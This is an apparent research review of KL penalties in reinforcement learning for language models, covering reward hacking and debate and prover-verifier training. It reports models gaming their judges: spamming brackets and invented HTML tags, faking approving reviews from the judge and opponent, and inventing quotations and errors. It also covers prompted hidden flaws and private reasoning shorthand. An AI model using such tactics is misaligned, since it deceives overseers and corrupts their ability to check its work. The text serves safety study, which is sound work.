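Many recent training recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues report that developers have generally dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as checking a final answer. They name GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, but say the Kimi developers kept it to make training more stable. *ARMOR* (2026) calls the penalty the standard defence against overoptimization, but notes that DAPO, a prominent refinement of GRPO, also removes it.

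The reasons are practical. The penalty slows learning, may not improve the result, and protects against errors that an exact answer-checker mostly doesn't make.

Some recipes that still use KL divergence measure it from a recent version of the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a filter that discards a failed attempt if the policy has moved too far, in KL divergence, since generating it. The filter avoids training on stale data but does not limit the policy's total distance from the original model.

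A weak KL penalty does little to keep the policy near the starting model. Suppose the reward is 0 or 1, β is 0.001, and the code sums the penalty over the whole text. The target distribution then multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is enough to make any successful strategy that the starting model could ever produce dominant. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports a GRPO run with a coefficient of 0.001 in which reward crashed to zero around step 900. It attributes the crash to a few samples that cause very large updates, which a penalty on the policy's average deviation doesn't prevent. A sufficiently strong penalty did stabilize training in a related set-up in the same paper.

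### What keeps an unpenalized model near its start

Without the KL penalty, any policy that earns the highest reward is optimal. For a pass/fail reward, many policies are tied because every policy that always passes earns 1. The training process then determines which of them the model learns.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that among the policies that solve a task, reinforcement learning picks the one closest to the starting model. At each step the policy samples its own outputs and reinforces the successes, which moves it toward its own distribution conditioned on success. Of all distributions that always succeed, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that produced the samples. They prove that, with a pass/fail reward and under some regularity conditions, repeating this process leads to the always-successful policy closest to the original model.

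If the policy can represent any distribution, training without the KL penalty ends at the starting model conditioned on passing, which is the limit of the target distribution as β goes to zero. If 1% of the starting model's solutions pass, the run would finish 4.6 nats from that model. Bayesian conditioning would therefore still describe the result without the penalty, at least for an ideal run against an exact checker.

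Researchers tested the idea by training a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained some versions through GRPO with no KL penalty and others through supervised fine-tuning on example answers. They made dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. The GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier scores on unrelated tests, which included following instructions and avoiding common misconceptions, while the scores of the supervised models fell much more.

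"RL's Razor" investigates why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training, using a small experiment in which a network labels handwritten digits as odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity. For a "4", the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all counted as correct. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy in classifying pictures of clothing. KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods. In the paper's language models it explained 71%. Supervised training also forgot very little when its answers came from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the starting model, so reinforcement learning's advantage came from the distribution it reached. Training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, so penalizing wrong answers did not explain the advantage.

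This is good evidence that unpenalized runs can stay fairly close, but it doesn't transfer easily to debate. A judge that returns a share of votes gives a graded reward, whose unpenalized optimum is the single highest-scoring speech. Real networks also don't satisfy the theorem's conditions, and a policy can drift in ways that don't affect its reward, as Gao and colleagues point out. Shenfeld and colleagues studied moderate-sized models and didn't study methods that reuse samples from older policies.

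In practice, three things keep an unpenalized model near its starting point. First, it learns only from texts it samples, so it rarely picks up a strategy it almost never tries. Second, algorithms such as PPO remove the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio on each batch. This limits the change per batch but not the total change. If every batch made a token 20% more probable, the token would be about 1,000 times as probable after 38 batches. Third, the run has a limited length, which the developer chooses.

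### How far runs go, and what happens to the text

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize online posts, with and without a KL penalty. A larger model compared its summaries with human ones. The starting model won 25.6% of the comparisons. After training with the penalty, the policy had a KL divergence of 9.2 and won 40.2%. Without the penalty, the KL divergence reached 192.6 and the policy won 7.2%, far less than before training.

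For a 50-token summary, 192.6 nats would be nearly 4 nats per token, so a typical token would be about 47 times as probable as under the starting model. Such a summary would have little in common with anything the starting model would write.

Bai and colleagues also noted that language models tuned with reinforcement learning typically have much narrower output distributions. This made some standard tests hard to use, because every acceptable answer could be something the tuned model would almost never write. It also threatened their plan to collect new comparisons, so they deployed model snapshots from several points in training at once.

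For oversight, the more serious question is whether a judge can still follow the text. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics problems. In one version, a rule checked the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was given the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

| | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
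|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, dropping the KL penalty did no harm and helped the smaller model, but with the judge it reduced the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%. Outputs filled up with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to give high scores even though it had the correct answer. A debate judge doesn't have the correct answer, so the success of training without the penalty on checkable tasks is weak support for training this way in debate.

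Hidden reasoning could drift further than speeches. A judge that can't understand a speech probably won't vote for it, so the reward gives the debater some reason to stay readable, at least to that judge. The judge never sees the hidden reasoning, so if only the final result earns reward, a private shorthand that works as well as ordinary English earns the same reward.

Even a tiny KL penalty can keep a model's reasoning from drifting into shorthand if the penalty covers the reasoning tokens. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning in a shorthand that diverges from the starting model by 0.5 nats per token, or 2,500 nats in total. At β = 0.001, summing the penalty over tokens subtracts 2.5 from the objective, more than the whole reward for winning. Averaging it over tokens subtracts only 0.0005, which barely discourages the shorthand. The same coefficient could therefore keep reasoning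 in plain language or have almost no effect on it, depending on whether the code sums or averages the penalty.

### Substitutes for the penalty

Kwa and colleagues argue that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works despite imperfect rewards. If they're right, improving the reward or the optimizer might protect quality better than limiting distance from the starting model does.

After ordinary training, Xu and colleagues fine-tune the reward model against an opponent that draws 64 responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The reward model learns to score those selected responses lower, relative to a reference policy, while still predicting the human preferences in its data. The resulting *pessimistic* reward model doesn't give high scores to responses that its data don't support.

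They then trained a policy on it without a KL penalty. The policy reached a KL divergence of 114.0 and won 40.8% of comparisons with human summaries. Adding a penalty reduced the win rate to 36.0%. On writing positive film reviews, the unpenalized policy scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training with a penalty.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is unnecessary when the reward model is pessimistic. Their results show that a policy far from the starting model can be good. On summaries, however, their method beat ordinary penalized training by only 0.6 points, and all the experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model. Their theorem compares the method only with best-of-n policies that the preference data cover. At a KL divergence of 114, the starting model no longer usefully restrains the policy, so the reward model has to be accurate on any output the policy might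 learn to produce.

Ackermann and colleagues change the optimizer. They argue that many exploits are narrow spikes in the reward, where a small change in the policy makes the score drop sharply. *Gradient regularization* penalizes the squared size of the reward's gradient with respect to the model's weights, which steers training toward broad, flat regions. To estimate the penalty, they compute the gradient, move the weights slightly along it, and compute it again. In one set-up, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

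Gradient regularization without a KL penalty had the highest accuracy in every column of the table. In a separate RLHF test, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with gradient regularization won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, against 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. The gradient grew sharply when judge hacking began, so a developer could monitor it as a warning sign.

The same paper found that the Bayesian account doesn't fully explain reference resets, the method used in ProRL. The account predicts that resets are equivalent to training once with a smaller β, but in these experiments no single value of β matched the results with resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the mismatch to resets also steering training toward flatter regions. The formula gives the best policy for a given β, but two runs with the same optimum can still reach different policies.

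Ackermann and colleagues call gradient regularization a promising candidate to fully replace KL penalties. Their language models had at most 3 billion parameters, and their theory assumes continuous outputs instead of text. They also acknowledge that the method could favour a region that is flat but wrong. A debate judge that prefers confident speeches on every topic would create such a region, since small changes to a confident speech would leave its score almost unchanged.

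In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) repair a model after training. They run the reweighting formula backwards. If the trained policy is the starting model multiplied by exp(r/β), then the ratio between the two models' probabilities determines the reward r, up to a constant. To estimate r, they train a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains several responses from the starting model. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's internal activity into many simpler features, then splits the estimated reward into parts that people can inspect.

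The researchers flag a feature as suspicious if it contributes an unusually large amount to the reward on known examples of hacking. They can then remove those features from the reward, or subtract them, and fine-tune the model again. They report a correlation of 0.89 between the reconstructed and true rewards, over 90% precision in identifying hacking features, and capabilities within 3% of the original model's.

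*IR³* still uses a KL penalty in its basic repair step, measured from the already trained model, so that removing a bad habit doesn't disturb the model's other behavior. For debate, its main attraction is that developers could find out what their judge had been rewarding without access to the training logs. But they would first need examples of speeches that had fooled the judge, and the method can't flag a trick that nobody has noticed.

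## What happened when debaters and provers were trained with reinforcement learning?

Only a few teams have trained language models as debaters or provers. They used different models, tasks and judges, and most set a weak KL penalty or report none, so their results give only indirect evidence about how much the starting model matters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review recent training runs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* and still call preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

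### Provers that a small verifier can check

Rewarding a model only for right answers can make its explanations much harder to understand, even with a KL penalty. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, researchers at OpenAI took a model from the GPT-4 family, lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text that included human-written proofs, and trained it with PPO on school mathematics problems. They penalized KL divergence from the initial model, using the small default coefficient from ChatGPT's training. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it worked each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

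The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. They collected 15,983 verdicts and left out four contractors who did no better than guessing. The contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

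To keep solutions checkable, the researchers added a verifier and trained in rounds. In each round, the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then trains against that verifier, and the researchers prompt it either to explain the solution helpfully or to include a subtle flaw. Both models return to their initial weights at the start of every round, so the prover's drift from the starting model can't build up across rounds. Only the mixture of solutions the verifier learns from changes between rounds.

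The reward depends on how convincing a solution is compared with others for the same problem. The training code shifts the verifier's scores so that they average zero. Any solution at or below the average earns −1. Above the average, a solution earns its score if it fits the prover's role and minus its score if it doesn't. Suppose a helpful prover writes three solutions:

| Solution | Shifted verifier score | Reward |
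|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong but mildly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −2.0 | −1 |

The correct but unconvincing solution earns less than the wrong one. The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked worse. The helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, and the researchers suspect the verifier learned to recognize these styles instead of checking the mathematics.

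With the reward in the table, the sneaky prover needed more training in later rounds to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and its flaws became harder to spot. By the end, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and contractors could check its solutions as well as the starting model's. However, it solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, 60% against 80% according to Kim and Lee. This loss is known as the *legibility tax*.

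The same small KL penalty applied to both provers, so the reward must account for most of the difference in legibility. The starting model's details seem to have mattered less, since training followed a similar course when the researchers repeated the game from a model without the mathematical fine-tuning.

The results depended heavily on the verifier's size. In the main runs, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. When it had a ten-thousandth, the prover produced repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but wrote illegible solutions, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. The researchers also trained separate provers only to attack the verifiers. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack of up to 8,000 steps, while those with a thousandth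 remained exploitable until the fourth round.

All of this relied on knowing the right answers. In one variant, which is closer to how debate works, the prover had no assigned role and earned only the verifier's score, with no check on correctness. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until its accuracy fell below 20%, then showed the verifier the solutions that had fooled it. The verifier generally became harder to exploit, but contractors in a small pilot study didn't get better at checking the solutions. The researchers warn that fatigue or practice may have affected the pilot.

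### Separating solving from explaining

Kim and Lee tried to remove the legibility tax by using separate models for correctness and legibility. They first trained a *solver* for correctness and froze it. A *translator* then rewrote the solver's work in a form that a verifier could check, while a sneaky translator, which had access to the true answer, generated arguments for a wrong one.

Their solver and translators started from Llama-2-7b-chat, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. They trained only a *rank-1 adapter*, a very small set of added weights, which also limits how much the model can change. The verifier started from Qwen2-1.5B. After eight rounds, the translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, and accuracy on new problems hardly changed:

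| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| One prover that both solves and explains | 22.3% |

The last row is their reproduction of the OpenAI game, and it probably overstates the tax. They used different models, changed the reward and stopped after four rounds. They also suggest that the single prover may have done worse because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

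Decoupling works partly because it makes the desired behaviour likely from the start. The translator's prompt contains the solver's answer and an instruction to keep it, so training doesn't have to find a correct answer that the starting model would rarely produce.

Kim and Lee didn't test whether people could check the results, and one of their examples gives some reason to doubt that they could. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The untrained translator writes out every step. After eight rounds of training, the translator writes that the library lent 42 books and then 126, and answers 168 without showing the addition. The trained sneaky translator writes the same two steps and answers 126. Every written step is correct in both versions, so a reader has to work out the missing step to know which answer is wrong.

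### Debaters trained on a judge's confidence

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found the first clear gain from training debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. An earlier attempt by Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic had not significantly improved the judge's accuracy. Both projects used hidden-story debates like those of Khan and colleagues, in which the judge sees only the passages that the debaters quote.

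Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned a long-context version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on debates by people and by GPT-4. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts to better calibrate its confidence. Before that fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

They didn't use ordinary reinforcement learning. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of outputs, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Their variant also uses how much more confident the judge was after one speech than after another. If r is the judge's confidence in the debater's side and π₀ is the reference model, the main part of the loss is lowest when

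$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)} \times e^{\gamma(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

The odds formula for KL-penalized reinforcement learning applies here with β/γ in place of β. Debate training used a β of 0.5 and a γ of 7, so the effective penalty coefficient is 0.071. If one speech raises the judge's confidence by 10 percentage points more than another, its odds relative to the other grow about 4 times. A trick that appears in 1 in 100 speeches would have to raise confidence by 33 points to make up half of the speeches in the target distribution.

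For consultants, γ was 10, so the effective coefficient was 0.05 and a 23-point gain would be enough. Debate and consultancy were therefore compared under different penalties, and some of the consultants' bad habits could come from their weaker penalty.

Training ran for two iterations. Each one added 7,512 pairs of speeches and started again from the supervised model. The final debater beat the supervised model in 82.5% of debates. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with debate training (p < 10⁻⁶) but didn't improve with consultancy training.

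The debaters learned to use more evidence, quoting 96% more words from the story than the supervised model did. The consultants quoted less and repeated themselves, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The supervised model had learned from transcripts full of quotations, so debate training strengthened a useful habit it already had. The debaters' win rates under their original judge and under a different one, an untrained GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned what worked on one particular judge.

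Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant seems to have come from showing the judge the case for both answers, rather than from rebuttal. Averaged over the training checkpoints, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate, 75% when it read arguments side by side from two consultants who never saw each other's, and 68% with a single consultant.

### A critic that learned spurious objections

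In 2026, Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning on mathematical problems, with a weaker language model as the judge ("Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking", LessWrong). According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver's answers became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Wells and colleagues started with Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, which could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The limit makes the gain in accuracy harder to interpret, because part of the gain may come from learning to reason briefly, which any training on these problems could teach. Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues mention a KL penalty or the length of the run in their summaries.

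Guan and Hou's unsuccessful prover-estimator run is hard to compare with these results because its starting model was so much smaller.

### Google DeepMind's debate runs

The runs by Kenton and colleagues are the most informative because they track the judge's errors throughout training and compare debate with a baseline that has no critic. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy trained against a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The judge alone could solve 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

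The judge's votes provided the reward, and the true answers were used only for evaluation. The training algorithm is proprietary. The paper reports no KL penalty and gives the length of training only as percentages of the full run.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone before the judge | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate between Alice and Bob | 4 | 74.7% |
| Alice alone, rewarded for verified answers | 1 | 77.3% |

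Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge-only baseline and training on verified answers. The estimated probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's is 99.87%, but this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

After the peak, the judge's verdicts in the baseline tracked the truth less and less, and Alice's accuracy fell while her reward rose. With debate, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held. This matters more than the two-point difference, because a developer without true answers couldn't tell when to stop the baseline run.

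Slower learning could explain some of this stability. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't show what a slower baseline would have done. But slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, because in preliminary tests, debates against a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, which suggests that Bob has to learn along with Alice.

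### What Alice learned without an opponent

In the baseline, Alice learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or Bob, approving her own solution. About 90% of her outputs did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

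In one published example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order through the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 was typed before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The answer is 704. Any subset of letters 1 to 7 may remain, and if k of them do, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, because the secretary may already have typed it or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. Alice answered 2⁷ = 128 because she assumed that letter 9 was always typed first after lunch.

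Alice then wrote a review in which Bob found no flaws and the judge followed every step. She ended by repeatedly remarking on being rewarded. The judge repeated her argument and gave her the win.

Alice's prompt may have made impersonation more likely from the start, since it told her that an opponent named Bob would look for errors and that she had to convince a judge. Kenton and colleagues don't report how often the starting model impersonated Bob or the judge. If it did so in 1 in 1,000 solutions, reaching 90% would require a KL divergence of at least 5.9 nats. At β = 0.05, a KL penalty would subtract about 0.3 from Alice's objective, so impersonation would still increase her objective if it raised her share of the votes by more than that.

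### What Bob learned

Debate removed most of these habits from Alice, though she still used shortcuts. Bob learned two main kinds of criticism. He pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often persuaded the judge. He also complained about ambiguous wording, for example when it was unclear whether a number had to be real. These complaints sometimes won a vote or two but rarely a majority.

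In one debate, Alice had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers. She derived a lower bound and assumed that the expression could reach it. Bob explained in under 100 words that at that value a cubic equation has only one real root, so no three positive numbers produce it. The judge agreed. In another debate, Alice was right, but Bob claimed that she had contradicted herself. The judge checked the algebra and rejected his objection.

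These results depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. In early experiments without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, stated them in the prompt and subtracted reward in proportion to any excess, after which the game became stable. They think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training without such measures. They acknowledge that a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

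The limit didn't make Bob honest. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and restricting its answers to 50 words, Bob relied mostly on bluffs, inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. A rebuttal round helped this judge, but in it Alice answered with capital letters and accusations of her own. The starting model and the kind of word limit were the same as before, so the weaker judge brought out the deception.

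To test whether Bob could have helped the judge more if he had been rewarded for the truth, the researchers froze Alice and trained Bob using true answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or because the judge was too unlikely to change its verdict. Bob's main difficulty therefore seems to have been persuading the judge rather than recognizing wrong solutions.

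### Training against the prompt

Kenton and colleagues also used prompts to test whether debate could correct a misaligned player. One prompt told Alice to solve each problem privately, then hide a subtle error in her visible solution so that the final answer was wrong. At first she complied, sometimes clumsily, as in one output that included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

Alice began with much lower accuracy than in the ordinary runs, but during training she stopped following the instruction to deceive and reached a similar peak. This happened with and without a critic. Solving the problem correctly was probably an easier way to win than hiding a mistake, so the reward pushed Alice away from deception.

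Training removed the prompted dishonesty only where it lost reward. A second prompt told Bob to make the judge reach the wrong verdict by any means. Against the weakened judge, he kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing him. Alice still became about as accurate as she did against an ordinary Bob, but the judge's verdicts were worse.

Training seems able to override a prompt that asks for honesty as well as a bad one. Bob's default instructions called him an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth, while another version told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. By the end of training, Bob attacked and nitpicked under both.

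A KL penalty would resist both changes, because training code normally measures divergence from the starting model under the same prompt. Suppose the deceptive prompt makes Alice answer wrongly 90% of the time. Moving to 75% correct takes at least 1.2 nats, so at β = 0.05 the penalty would subtract only 0.06 from her reward, and she would still have good reason to stop deceiving. A much stronger penalty would help preserve the prompted behavior, whether honest or not. The researchers also describe these tests as mild. A model that had learned to deceive through earlier training might be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

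### Exploits carry over to new problems

The gap between Alice's reward on training problems and her reward on new ones was much larger when she was trained on verified answers than when she was trained on the judge's votes. The gap grew when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the data.

The researchers attribute this to the judge's weaknesses, which may be the same on every question, whereas mathematical skill is often specific to a kind of question. A model that learns to sound authoritative can do so on any question, so even a few exploitable training problems could teach it a habit that spreads to many others.

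Two other attempts to prevent hacking without a critic made matters worse. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### Comparing the runs

These runs differ in model, task, judge and training method, so nobody can attribute a difference in their results to the KL penalty.

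| Run | Starting model | Limits on movement | Judge | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* | GPT-4 family, lightly tuned on mathematics | Small KL penalty; fresh start each round | Small verifier, retrained each round | Several rounds, up to 8,000 steps each | Legible solutions, lower accuracy than training for correctness |
| Kim and Lee | Llama-2-7b-chat | β = 0.001; rank-1 adapter; fresh start each round | Qwen2-1.5B, retrained each round | 8 rounds | Almost no loss of accuracy |
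| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuned on debates | Effective β of 0.071 | GPT-4-Turbo, tuned on human verdicts | 2 iterations | Judge accuracy up 4 points |
| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Not given in the summaries | Weaker language model | Not given in the summaries | More accurate solver, judge-hacking critic |
| Kenton and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class, after supervised fine-tuning | No KL penalty reported; word limits; lower learning rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen | Given only as percentages | Peak of 74.7% against 72.6% without a critic |

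Comparisons within a single run are more useful. The OpenAI researchers used the same KL coefficient with two rewards, and only one kept the solutions readable. Kenton and colleagues used one starting model with several prompts and two strengths of judge, and the reward mostly determined the players' final behavior. In these experiments, the starting model affected which habits were easy to learn in training, but good habits it already had were not reliably preserved.

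Some of the learned habits were probably common before training. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters already quoted the story, and a chat model asked to criticize a solution can easily write too much or quibble about wording. But the starting model presumably seldom wrote fake reviews by Bob, and the OpenAI model would almost never have written the unintelligible solutions it ended up producing. Nobody published the starting frequencies of these behaviours, so it is partly a guess which habits were amplified and which were new. Developers could easily check by sampling a few thousand outputs from the starting model and counting how often each behaviour appears.

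### Did word limits do the work of a KL penalty?

In the DeepMind runs, the word limit had some of the effect people expect from a KL penalty, because it stopped a player from exploiting the judge by moving to an extreme. It also limits divergence indirectly, by restricting length. A critic that drifts by 0.05 nats per token diverges by about 6.5 nats over a 130-token critique and 50 nats over a 1,000-token one. But the limit applies only to the visible critique, so it did not restrict how far training could move Bob's hidden reasoning.

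A KL penalty would have been a poor way to stop the long critiques, because a penalty strong enough to do so would also have kept Bob from learning much else. Suppose that 1 in 20 of the starting model's critiques is very long, and that a long critique wins 95% of the time instead of 40%. At β = 0.05, long critiques would make up over 99.9% of the target distribution. Keeping them below 10% would take a β of about 0.74. At that β, a good kind of critique that started at 10% and won 20 percentage points more often than the alternatives would rise only to about 13%.

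The researchers could set a precise word limit because they had already seen what Bob was doing. The limit did not prevent invented quotations, which fit easily into 100 words. A KL penalty also applies to exploits that nobody has noticed, but it discourages them only in proportion to how rare they were at the start of training. A direct test would train the same debaters against the same judge with a word limit, with a KL penalty and with both, then compare how often the judge is wrong at equal accuracy.
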